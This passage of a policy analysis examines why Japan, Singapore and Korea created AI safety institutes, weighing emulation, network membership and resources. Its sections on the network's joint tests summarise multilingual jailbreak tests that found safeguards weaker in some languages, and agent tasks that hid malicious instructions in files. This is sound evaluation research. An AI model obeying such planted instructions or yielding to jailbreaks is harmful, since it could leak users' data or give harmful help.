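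Kim had also asked the government for a testing facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. An agent that misbehaved there could not damage other systems. He wanted companies and governments to agree on procedures for reporting accidents abroad that affect Korean users, and to keep logs of what an AI system was told and what it did. Without these logs, investigators cannot tell whether the user's instructions or the system's own error caused the harm.

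Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party, made the most direct proposal to change the institute's status. In September 2026 he argued that being part of ETRI made it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate AI independently. He wanted parliament to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and power over its own personnel.

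Before he made his proposal, lawmakers had introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) describes bills on high-risk models, AI agents, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, but none on the institute's status. Government policy did favour his method. On 6 November the president's AI strategy committee decided that ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before drafting new ones, according to *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (OhmyNews, 2026). The ministry was also preparing its own package of changes to the Act, with help from a study group of more than 40 experts.

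The committee made an exception for defence, which the AI Basic Act largely leaves out, and Korea may found a second institute for it. In January 2026 Yoo Yong-won and Boo Seung-chan, lawmakers from opposing parties, introduced a bill to create a separate safety institute for military AI (ZDNet Korea, *유용원·부승찬 의원 '국방인공지능법' 대표발의*, 2026). By March a research agency under the defence procurement administration had commissioned a plan for such a body (ZDNet Korea, *군사용 AI 법적 공백 메운다*, 2026). If it is founded, the Pangyo institute would keep its civilian role, and the two bodies would have to compete for the same few specialists or share them.

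Lee's amendment would deal with the first part of the conflict of interest, since ETRI would no longer employ the people who test models that compete with its own. It would do less about the ministry's part, because an independent institute would still need an annual budget. If the science ministry continued to provide it, the institute would still be testing models that its funder had helped to create.

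## Emulation of the British and American institutes

Korean officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan before they settled what their own institute would do. A government may make such visits to find out whether a foreign idea suits it, or it may have already decided to adopt the idea and only want to get the details right. Researchers who study how policies spread between governments have examined this difference for decades, and their concepts can be used to test more closely whether the three Asian governments copied Britain and the United States.

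### Four ways for a policy to spread

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define diffusion as occurring when a government's decisions depend systematically on earlier decisions in other countries. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently, even if they end up with the same policy. That is a serious possibility here, because every rich country faced the same shock when chatbots came into general use, and several governments might have set up testing bodies without following one another.

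If governments do influence one another, Simmons and her co-authors see four mechanisms:

- In coercion, a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, changes the costs and benefits for a weaker one, for example by attaching conditions to a loan.
- In competition, a government follows a rival because it fears losing investment or export sales.
- In learning, evidence from abroad changes what a government believes, above all evidence that a policy has worked.
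- In emulation, a government adopts a policy because it has become the proper thing for such a state to have, or because states it admires or counts as its peers have it.

In theories of emulation, policymakers think they are choosing the best practice, but they often cannot tell with certainty whether one policy is better than another, so they follow prevailing theory and prominent examples. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) makes a related argument that organisations grow more alike through three processes. Coercive pressure comes from rules and dependence. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when they are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. The paper links this growing similarity to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, among other factors.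 Both were present in AI safety in late 2023, when there was no agreed measure of a safe model. These conditions make imitation likely, but they do not show that it happened.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning from emulation, which it calls "imitation". Learners look at an action and its consequences, while imitators look at who took the action. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burnt is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

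Shipan and Volden tested the mechanisms on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured imitation by whether a city became more likely to pass a law once its nearest larger neighbour had one. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the law, since more adoptions give officials more to learn from. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and smaller cities imitated more and learned less than larger ones.

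National governments differ from cities, and three cases are too few for statistics of this kind. Shipan and Volden also admit that their categories are less distinct in practice than in theory. Simmons and colleagues similarly concede that officials short of time may study only a few successful countries, and that the less they study, the closer their learning comes to emulation.

### Timing and study

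If Japan, Singapore and Korea were emulating Britain and the United States, one would expect them to have used the same name and vocabulary, acted soon after these prestigious pioneers, done little to study their own needs, and ended up with institutes that looked like the originals but did not work like them.

Fumio Kishida joined the British summit online on 2 November 2023, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), and announced Japan's institute seven weeks later. Singapore designated its institute six and a half months after the summit, and Korea opened its own after almost thirteen months. If imitation fades as quickly among countries as Shipan and Volden found it does among cities, Japan is the most likely of the three to have imitated the British and American institutes, and Korea the least likely.

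The founding date of Singapore's institute depends on whether one counts the Digital Trust Centre, which the minister announced on 1 June 2022. The Centre for Future Generations uses that date, which would make the institute 17 months older than the British one it supposedly copied.

None of the three governments could have learned from results when it committed to an institute. The British evaluations that Araujo and colleagues describe appeared in an update of 20 May 2024, three months after Japan's institute opened, one day before President Yoon announced Korea's, and two days before Singapore designated its own. Shipan and Volden point out that policymakers cannot learn from a policy that nobody has tried, and this one had barely begun when the three governments adopted it.

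The important question is whether these governments wanted an institute because of which countries already had one. Asking whether they judged the policy first does not help, because nobody in 2023 could have judged whether a safety institute worked. Every early adopter, including the United States, acted without that judgment.

Evidence of domestic study might help show whether these governments were simply copying the British and American institutes. Japan's AI Strategy Council met for only 25 minutes on the morning Kishida announced the institute to it, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of its seventh meeting (2023). Any serious comparison of options must have taken place elsewhere, and the government does not seem to have published one. Singapore's institute describes its purpose as addressing gaps in "global AI safety sciences", which refers to the world's needs, not Singapore's,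 but IMDA had spent years finding out what local companies needed from AI testing.

Korea's study of foreign institutes was the most visible, but it apparently came in an unusual order, after the decision to create its own. Yoon announced the institute in May 2024. Yoo, Noh and colleagues, at a Korean research institute for software policy, examined the British, American and Japanese institutes in a report written after that announcement. The science ministry described its own visits abroad as the basis for the institute's vision, functions and operating plans, which it presented in October. Simmons and colleagues mention a distinction between simple learning, which changes a government's choice of means, and a deeper kind, which changes its ends. On this evidence, Korea learned how to run a safety institute, but it is much less clear that it had learned that it needed one. A government can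 emulate others in deciding to create an institute and still learn carefully from them how to run it.

### Features taken over and left out

The table compares the three institutes with four features of the early British and American ones.

| Feature | Japan | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "AI Safety Institute" | Yes, spelled out phonetically in Japanese and still in use in July 2026 | Yes, as a second title beside "Digital Trust Centre" | Yes, in translation and still in use in November 2026 |
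| A focus on evaluations | Yes, but at first on methods and criteria | Partly: one of four research areas at the centre, with most practical testing at IMDA | Yes, with a division for it |
| No regulatory power | Yes, though a planned law would give it a technical part in investigations | Yes for the centre, but its partner IMDA is a regulator | Yes |
| In-house testing of frontier models | No at the start; planned from 2026 | Limited, largely through joint tests with other institutes | Yes, on a small scale and without assured access before release |

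The name is the strongest sign of copying. Japanese has an ordinary word for a research institute, *kenkyūjo*, but the government spelled the English words "safety" and "institute" phonetically instead. In an early 2024 paper on how the new body would work, Japan's Cabinet Office used the same spelling for the British institute and devoted a reference page to it.

The name also fits badly, because the Japanese institute announced that it would do no research and development. This suggests that Japan copied the name from the British and American institutes. However, Japanese often borrows English words, and officials may have preferred the phonetic version because it did not promise a research laboratory.

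*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name four months later. None of the three Asian institutes followed. If admiration for Britain and the United States had still been driving their choices, they would probably have shown some sign of change. The imitation may have been a single event in 2023 and 2024, or the name may have become useful for other reasons. Korea's parliament, for example, had provided for an AI safety institute in the AI Basic Act two months before the British change.

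All three Asian governments set up their institutes without regulatory powers, although the EU's AI Office, which also acts as a safety institute, can exercise legal powers under the EU's AI Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Japan relied on voluntary guidelines, and Singapore's minister had ruled out a general AI law for the time being, so neither government had such powers to give its institute. Either would probably have set up an advisory body even without the British example. Korea is a better test of British influence because it passed an AI law with duties and penalties but still kept enforcement away from its institute. That may reflect the British model, or just the common view that companies will be more open with a tester that cannot fine them.

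The British institute's testing of some of the most advanced models before their release matters most to its reputation, but it is the feature that the three governments copied least. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) judges that no other independent body has achieved this level of access. A government cannot obtain such access by decree, because it requires specialists, computing power and the trust of a few companies, most of them American. Japan did not try to obtain it at first.

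Scholars of emulation would expect a gap between form and function. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Strang and Chang, which found that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. A norm can be strong enough for governments to endorse it before they are able to act on it, and Simmons and colleagues do not attribute the gap to bad faith.

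Japan's gap is different because Japan is a rich country and said openly from the start that its institute would use other institutes' evaluations. An institute that existed for show would have had more reason to be vague about this. The Japanese government has been trying to close the gap since 2026.

None of the three governments seems to have copied the American choice of a national measurement agency as host. Japan, Singapore and Korea all have national measurement institutes: Japan's belongs to AIST, Singapore's to the research agency A*STAR, and Korea's is KRISS. Following the American arrangement closely would have meant placing the new AI safety institutes there. The three governments may have borrowed the general idea of using an existing agency, but governments do this so often that they hardly needed a foreign example. Emulation therefore explains the institutes' name much better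 than their choice of host.

### What the founders said about foreign examples

METI opened its launch notice by presenting the Japanese institute as a response to "growing international interests" in AI safety. METI named the American and British institutes twice, both times as partners, and cited no accident, complaint or risk in Japan as a reason for acting. Kishida had made the same case in December, saying that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing", according to Digital Watch.

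These statements are good evidence of influence from abroad, because METI and Kishida made them at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. They are weaker evidence of emulation, because officials could honestly have used the same words whatever the reason for that influence. International interest may convince a government that a problem is real, which is closer to learning, or make it fear being the only large economy without an institute, which is emulation.

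The Cabinet Office's paper from early 2024 is more revealing because officials wrote it to organise the work. They planned to publish a Japanese translation of NIST's risk management framework by the end of March and a comparison between it and Japan's own guidelines by the end of May. They also planned to exchange views with the heads of the British and American institutes in March and settle a policy on international cooperation by May. Guidance on what to evaluate was due around July, and a draft procedure for red teaming around August.

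Japan opened its institute in February and scheduled talks with the heads of the British and American institutes for March. This order indicates that the government had already decided to have an institute when it planned the talks. Under the plan, officials also wanted to connect the American framework with guidelines that Japan had already drafted for its own businesses, which shows they were working out what Japanese companies would need.

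Araujo and colleagues think the British process heavily influenced the first institutes, and theirs is the most informed outside judgement available. But influence is broader than emulation. A government that studied the British proposal closely, rejected half of it and adopted the rest for its own reasons would also be heavily influenced.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's institute gives a different account of its origins. In slides of July 2026, AISI Japan wrote that Japan founded it after discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as G7 chair in May 2023 to work out international rules for generative AI. A timeline in the slides puts the institute between agreement on the process's policy framework in December 2023 and the creation of a group of supporting countries in May 2024. The British summit appears only as a link in the page's footnotes.

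Some evidence from the time supports this account. When Kishida announced the institute on 21 December 2023, the Hiroshima process was the first item on the council's agenda, together with draft guidelines for businesses. The short official notice, *AI Strategy Council* (2023), lists these and "other matters" but does not mention the institute. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister responsible for science and technology policy, was present, and two years later, as prime minister, she ordered the institute's expansion.

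The G7 process also gave Japan its own reason to want better evaluations. According to Digital Watch, the G7 had agreed on an 11-point voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October and on wider guidelines in December. Checking whether companies follow such a code takes expertise, and Digital Watch expected the new institute to help prepare for third-party certification.

But the Hiroshima process does not explain why the body took the form of an AI safety institute. Germany and Italy also took part in it as G7 members and signed the Seoul statement on a network of institutes, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists them only as potential members, not among the ten initial ones. Singapore and Korea set up institutes even though they are outside the G7. The same comparison weakens the British explanation, because Germany and Italy had also attended the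 smaller meeting at Bletchley. Neither event was enough to produce an institute, so something in Japanese politics must have made the difference. One possibility is that Japan wanted to lead. The government's innovation strategy for 2024, which the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) presented in its January 2025 slides, promised that Japan would continue to exercise international leadership through the Hiroshima process and other means. A country that wanted to be seen as an author of the world's AI rules would have found it hard to leave the testing to others.

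Japan's AI safety institute has good reason to trace its origin to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process rather than the Bletchley summit, because a domestic origin makes Japan look like a leader instead of a follower. The institute would probably give this account whether or not it were true, so the account is weak evidence of why the government acted.

The emphasis in Japanese official documents apparently moved from the British institute to the Hiroshima process within a year. METI's English launch notice of February 2024 refers to the American and British institutes but not to Hiroshima, and the Cabinet Office's paper from about the same time has a reference page on the British institute. By January 2025, the Japanese institute's slides began their account of its background with Kishida's proposal of the Hiroshima process. This change cannot have been a reaction to the renaming of the British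 institute, which came a month later.

The comparison has limits, since a brief press notice leaves out much that a slide with a timeline can include. The December 2023 agenda also shows that officials did not invent the connection afterwards. Most plausibly, the Hiroshima process accounts for much of Japan's interest in evaluating AI, while the name, the date and the idea of giving the job to an institute came from the British summit. Later retellings made the Hiroshima process more prominent than it had been at the time.

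### Singapore and Korea

Emulation can explain little about Singapore's institute beyond its name, because the government launched AI Verify before the British institute existed. Singapore may even have influenced the British institute. According to the Cabinet Office's page on that institute, Britain planned from the beginning to work with the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind.

Professional standards better explain much of the resemblance. The Digital Trust Centre's goals for trustworthy AI come from NIST's framework, the same document that Japan planned to translate. The framework is older than any safety institute, and it spread through engineers and standards officials who needed a common vocabulary. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure. This American influence would have reached Japan and Singapore even if neither government had wanted an institute.

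Korea showed more signs of competition. When the science minister named ETRI as the host in May 2024, a newspaper article carried by Daum described such institutes as "a global trend" and listed the countries that already had one or were setting one up. When the institute opened in November, Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute* called it the sixth in the world. That ranking depends on the definition, since Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies a month earlier. The ministry also wanted the institute to represent the whole Asia-Pacific region, though Japan and Singapore had at least as strong a claim to that role.

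Simmons and colleagues, however, define competition more narrowly, requiring a government to believe that the policy will affect trade or investment fairly soon. Kim Myuhng-joo, the Korean institute's director, hoped to spare exporters from repeating safety tests abroad, but he was still discussing this with foreign officials when the institute opened, so any gain was well in the future. A race for standing among neighbours is closer to emulation of one's peers, which Simmons and colleagues treat as a distinct form of emulation. For Korea, Japan's example may have mattered as much as Britain's.

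There is little sign of coercion. Simmons and colleagues' test for it requires a powerful actor that favoured the policy and a channel through which it pressed countries that depended on it. Britain and the United States certainly favoured institutes. Britain offered to help other governments build testing capacity, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched the network at Seoul. Yet neither country seems to have made threats or attached conditions. Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer influence, in which countries match a powerful country's choice because it is the obvious way to coordinate and all of them gain from doing so. That could well apply to governments that wanted a place in the network.

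### The missing study

No published study appears to apply diffusion theory to the AI safety institutes. Commentators have raised the question of emulation but have not tested it. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes the British and American institutes as an example to others and leaves open whether later institutes will copy them or look for a model better suited to local needs. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer asks whether developing countries will emulate the approach of the United States, Britain and Europe or overturn it.

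Statistical tests like those of Shipan and Volden would be difficult. They had data on 675 cities over 25 years, whereas about ten governments set up institutes or similar offices in little more than a year. A study would have to rely on documents and interviews, and it would need to include countries that had the means to found an institute but did not. For Japan, the most important documents date from the seven weeks between the Bletchley summit and Kishida's announcement. If those documents mainly list which countries already had institutes or were planning them, they would be strong evidence of emulation.

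## Membership of the international network

Governments may also have had a more practical reason than emulation for setting up AI safety institutes. Some might have done so mainly to take part in the institutes' international network, which began in November 2024. How well this explains the Japanese, Singaporean and Korean institutes depends on what members gained from the network and what they needed to join.

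### From Seoul to San Francisco

The leaders who signed the Seoul Statement of Intent on 21 May 2024 represented Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. They promised little in the text, which the UK government published. They listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring accidents, and creating tests and data sets together. They also expressed an ambition to build a network "among key partners", but did not say who could join, what membership required or when it would start.

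The eventual members differed slightly from the signatories. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members. In September 2024 Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, confirmed that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS. Kenya had not signed the Statement of Intent but had joined a broader ministerial statement the next day, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, text in "The World and Japan" Database).

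The American institute became the network's first chair when the ten members met in San Francisco that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and "inclusion", which meant sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each area with "where appropriate" or a similar phrase.

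The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. A week before its institute opened, Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years through the institute's programme. This $7.2 million was the largest sum in the announcement, but the individual pledges add up to the announced total only if Korea's is counted for a single year.

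### A new name and a British coordinator

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as the British and American institutes' names already did, and "institutes", so it no longer suggests that a member needs to have an institute.

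The British and American governments describe the network differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the basis for adopting AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the network and says the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

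In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions on evaluation. Most of the points in UK AISI's version, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are basic good practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe it fully enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings in language policymakers can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, the subject on which Singapore had done the most work.

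Members had not settled whether a test should start from a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not settled how to do so.

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first practical guide, *Best Practice* (2026), at about the same time. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It advises evaluators to check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgements. It leaves out red teaming, AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. It therefore excludes much of the work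 the British institute is known for.

The guide builds mainly on a NIST draft. It also lists Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore's IMDA, and the British institute's Inspect as sources of ready-made tests, and refers readers to IMDA's Starter Kit. Singapore's institute wrote a paper on one open question, how to test whole systems, and the Canadian and French institutes took up two of the others, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

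Members planned to work next on guidance for testing agents. They seem to have moved from testing models together to writing advice for others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, checked in October 2026 and found no joint test later than the one of July 2025. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wanted to link its work with that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

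### Membership as a motive

The argument that governments set up institutes to join the network has three premises:

1. A seat in the network was valuable to them.
2. A government needed a named national body to get a seat.
3. Giving an existing body the title was the fastest way to have one.

If all three are true, a government that wanted a seat had good reason to put its institute inside an existing agency, even if it neither admired the British institute nor was short of money. The argument is about what governments expected in 2024, so the network's later development is only indirect evidence, though it does show whether those expectations were reasonable.

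### The joint tests

The most visible benefit of membership was testing models with other institutes. Members ran three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test, so the problems they encountered are more important than the models' scores.

For the pilot in November 2024, the American and British institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its "closed-domain hallucinations", details a model invents when it should rely only on a given text. Adan and colleagues report that the American institute tested 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers also learned that small differences in method can change the results. This was awkward for Japan, which had planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations.

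Members presented the second test in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part in detail.

The testers took 699 prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They used English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages had only part of the set. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, then people who knew the language did the same, and the human judgement counted where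 the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The exception was privacy, where results were worse in English than in other languages. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts.

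The model that acted as judge was less reliable than the testers wanted. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. When they disagreed, the judge had usually accepted an answer that gave harmful help after a warning. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model being tested explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought that so much practical detail encouraged the user.

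These figures are only indicative, because the testers used two models, usually ran each prompt once and had few reviewers. Translation also caused problems that better wording could not fix. The Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry therefore no longer tested copyright infringement, because his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

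The third test, in July 2025, was on AI agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for Singapore's part, half on fraud and half on leaks. Members worked in English and eight other languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. They tested two models as agents, a larger one with private weights and a smaller one with public weights, and used two other models as judges.

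Few public tests for agents existed, so the testers rewrote many chatbot questions as instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They also wrote simulated tools, so no real money moved when an agent tried to send it. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file that the agent opened contained a malicious instruction, or the task had a hidden risk, such as a password in one of several messages the agent had to post. An agent that refused everything would have failed the innocent tasks.

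Adan and colleagues report that human reviewers and the automated judges disagreed on 15 to 41 per cent of the agents' results, depending on the judge. For most kinds of risk, they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judging an agent is harder than judging a single answer because the reviewer has to follow everything the agent did, including which tools it used and what it told the user afterwards.

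Adan and colleagues also recorded each member's part in the three tests. The table gives their findings for the three Asian institutes.

| Joint test | Japan | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | No recorded role | Led, with the United States and Britain | No recorded role |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Co-led the language part and ran its own tests in Japanese | Led the language part and ran the main tests | Reviewed Korean answers and translated cybersecurity tests |
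| Agents, July 2025 | Translated tasks and reviewed Japanese results | Led the part on leaks and fraud and ran the main tests | Ran its own variations, reviewed Korean results and helped analyse the cybersecurity records |

Singapore gained the most from its membership. It wrote the guides for human reviewers and ran the main tests in its parts of the second and third exercises on its own platform, which gave it a strong influence on what counted as a safe answer. Only Singapore and Britain led in all three exercises. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes Singapore as co-leader of the network's work on testing.

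Korea's role grew quickly, from language work a few months after its institute opened to running models itself by the following July. Japan started as a co-leader, but its role shrank over the same period, which fits the Cabinet Office's later criticism of its institute's testing ability. Japan's contribution to the second test included 48 prompts from the National Institute of Informatics. The Cabinet Office accused the safety institute of presenting such data as its own, but Vij and colleagues, who include the safety institute's director, credit the informatics institute.

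Adan and colleagues warn that the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, and that an institute with no recorded role may still have contributed. They also cannot tell whether an institute with a small role wanted a larger one. Canada is a rich country but has no record of running a model in any of the tests, so money alone does not explain who did what.

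### Agreements and access to models

Membership may also have helped governments reach agreements with one another, though they did not need the network to do so. Singapore's agreements with Britain and the European Union date from November 2024, the month the network first met, but Singapore had begun working with Britain a year earlier, before its centre had the title of AI safety institute. According to the Atlantic Council, the EU's AI Office and the American institute had already announced in April 2024 that they would develop evaluation tools together.

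Japan and Korea made their most prominent agreements with companies. Membership in the network may have made their institutes more attractive partners for Anthropic and OpenAI, but developers also signed agreements directly with Korea's science ministry and Singapore's IMDA.

The clearest bilateral result of membership is the test of data leaks by AI agents that Korea and Singapore published in June 2026. It grew out of a problem members noticed in the third joint test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service tasks that the two institutes designed together. Each institute built its own version of the test environment, to see whether differences between the versions would affect the findings. Another language model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

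The institutes scored each agent separately on whether it completed the task and whether it protected the data, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They also counted how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step, because an agent that never sends an e-mail cannot leak data in it and could look safe when it is only incompetent. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Two small institutes could probably have run this project without a network, but they would have been less likely to identify the problem or find a partner.

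The network has done much less to give its members access to unreleased models. The first two joint tests used models that anyone could download. The larger agent in the third was closed, but the aim was to study testing methods, and Seah and colleagues did not name the agent. Japan and Korea were still seeking access in the second half of 2026. The Seoul signatories had mentioned sharing information about models, so a government might reasonably have hoped for more.

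The reports, the guide and the prompts for the second test are public, so non-members such as Germany can use them as easily as members can. Only members get the practical experience, the contacts and some say in the methods that other evaluators may adopt. These benefits were very useful to Singapore, which had tools it wanted others to use. They were also of some use to Japan and Korea, which learned how poorly some safeguards worked in their own languages. Membership was therefore valuable, although its value depended heavily on how much work a member put in.

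### Whether members needed an institute

It is less clear that a seat required a named national body. The European Commission took its seat through the AI Office, a regulator with an AI safety unit, and the mission statement was worded broadly enough to include such bodies. For the second test, Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including its national science agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

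Kenya was not among the leaders in Seoul, and the British government did not count it among the countries with an institute in May 2024. The United States announced Kenya's membership four months later. The founders wanted members from every region, and Kenya was the only one from Africa, so geography probably mattered more than what Kenya had already built. Adan and colleagues report that its institute had a permanent team by 2026, but they found no record that it had its own computing power for tests.

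Korea is an even better counterexample because it is one of the three cases and became a founding member before its institute opened. TIME's account of the meeting listed South Korea among the countries whose institutes made up the network, so Korea was already publicly treated as a country with an institute.

Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, set up no institute and did not become founding members, which seems to support the premise. But it is not clear that the lack of an institute kept them out. They may not have wanted seats, or may have been content to let the Commission represent them, though France was a member alongside the Commission.

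Each member of the network needed a public body that could send technical staff to meetings and do a share of the work. Japan, Singapore and Korea all had such bodies before 2024, and none of these bodies needed a new title to take part. Six months after Singapore's Digital Trust Centre became a safety institute, the US Commerce Department still used the centre's old name when it announced the results of the pilot test, listing the "US AISI, UK AISI, and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre" as the leaders.

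But governments had to decide before they knew any of this. In May 2024 nobody had published rules for membership, and the UK government described the future network as bringing together public institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". An official who read this could sensibly conclude that a country without an institute risked being left out. Some governments may therefore have believed the premise, although it is false.

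### The order of events

The third premise, that designation was the fastest way to get a seat, depends on dates. The two most important for comparison are 21 May 2024, when the leaders signed the Statement of Intent, and 20 November 2024, when the network first met.

| | Japan | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government announced an institute | 21 December 2023 | 22 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
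| Institute opened or received the title | 14 February 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 |
| Compared with the Seoul statement | 97 days before | 1 day after | 190 days after |
| Compared with the first meeting | 280 days before | 182 days before | 7 days after |

Japan opened its institute too early for a seat in this network to have been the motive, but it may have wanted an organisation that could deal with the British and American institutes as an equal, whether or not anyone ever founded a network. A hosted secretariat was a quick way to get one, though not as quick as a designation. The institute opened 55 days after Kishida announced it.

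Singapore fits the argument best. Its government publicised the designation the day after the leaders declared their ambition to form a network. Designation was fast, and it committed Singapore to little if the network failed. But Singapore had more than enough testing experience to be welcome without the title, and the first meeting was still six months away. The dates suggest that Singapore timed the announcement for the summit, but they do not show that it would have lost its place by waiting.

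Korea gives the strongest direct evidence that a government wanted to join the network. President Yoon made membership part of his public case for the institute from the day he announced it. The fastest route would have been to give the title to an existing body, as Singapore did with its centre. The science minister could have done this with ETRI or one of its laboratories on 22 May, when he named ETRI as the host, but the government instead spent 189 days setting up a new institute. Its wish to join explains why it announced an institute at the summit, but membership did not require most of what it built afterwards.

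## Limited resources and existing expertise

Saving resources is a more ordinary motive than admiring Britain or wanting a place in a network. A government short of money, specialists or time can use an agency it already has, whatever other countries are doing. An existing agency relieves some of these shortages much better than others.

A host agency saves time because it can already sign contracts and employ people, so an institute inside it does not have to wait for legislation. Japan's institute opened less than two months after Kishida announced it. In a sponsored interview with the news site Mynavi in February 2026, Hiramoto, then the institute's secretary-general and a deputy director, said it opened quickly because officials had already been drafting AI guidelines for business. He did not mention IPA, the institute's host, as a reason, though its existing payroll and offices must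 have helped.

A host agency saves an institute money mainly on overheads such as accounts, contracts, personnel and computer systems. If a free-standing body needed eight people for this work whatever its size, they would make up more than a quarter of an institute of 30 people but 4 per cent of one with 200. The saving is therefore significant for a small institute but trivial for a large one. Computing power and good evaluators cost much the same with or without a host.

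A host agency eases a safety institute's shortage of specialists only if it already employs the right ones. An agency with hundreds of network engineers may still have nobody who can judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work.

### Staff and money

The three governments have published very uneven figures, and many of these cover more or less than the institute itself.

| Body | Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
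|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute | March 2026 | About 30 people | Full-time and part-time staff | AISI Japan |
| Japan's institute | April 2026 | 31 people | Includes staff who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN | Cabinet Office |
| Japan's institute | Fiscal 2024 | ¥380 million | Supplementary budget | Cabinet Office |
| Japan's institute | Fiscal 2025 | ¥8.8 billion | Supplementary budget to strengthen the institute, including work by AIST | Cabinet Office |
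| IPA (host) | February 2025 | More than 600 specialists | The whole agency | Hiramoto |
| Singapore's institute | November 2026 | No separate figures found | | |
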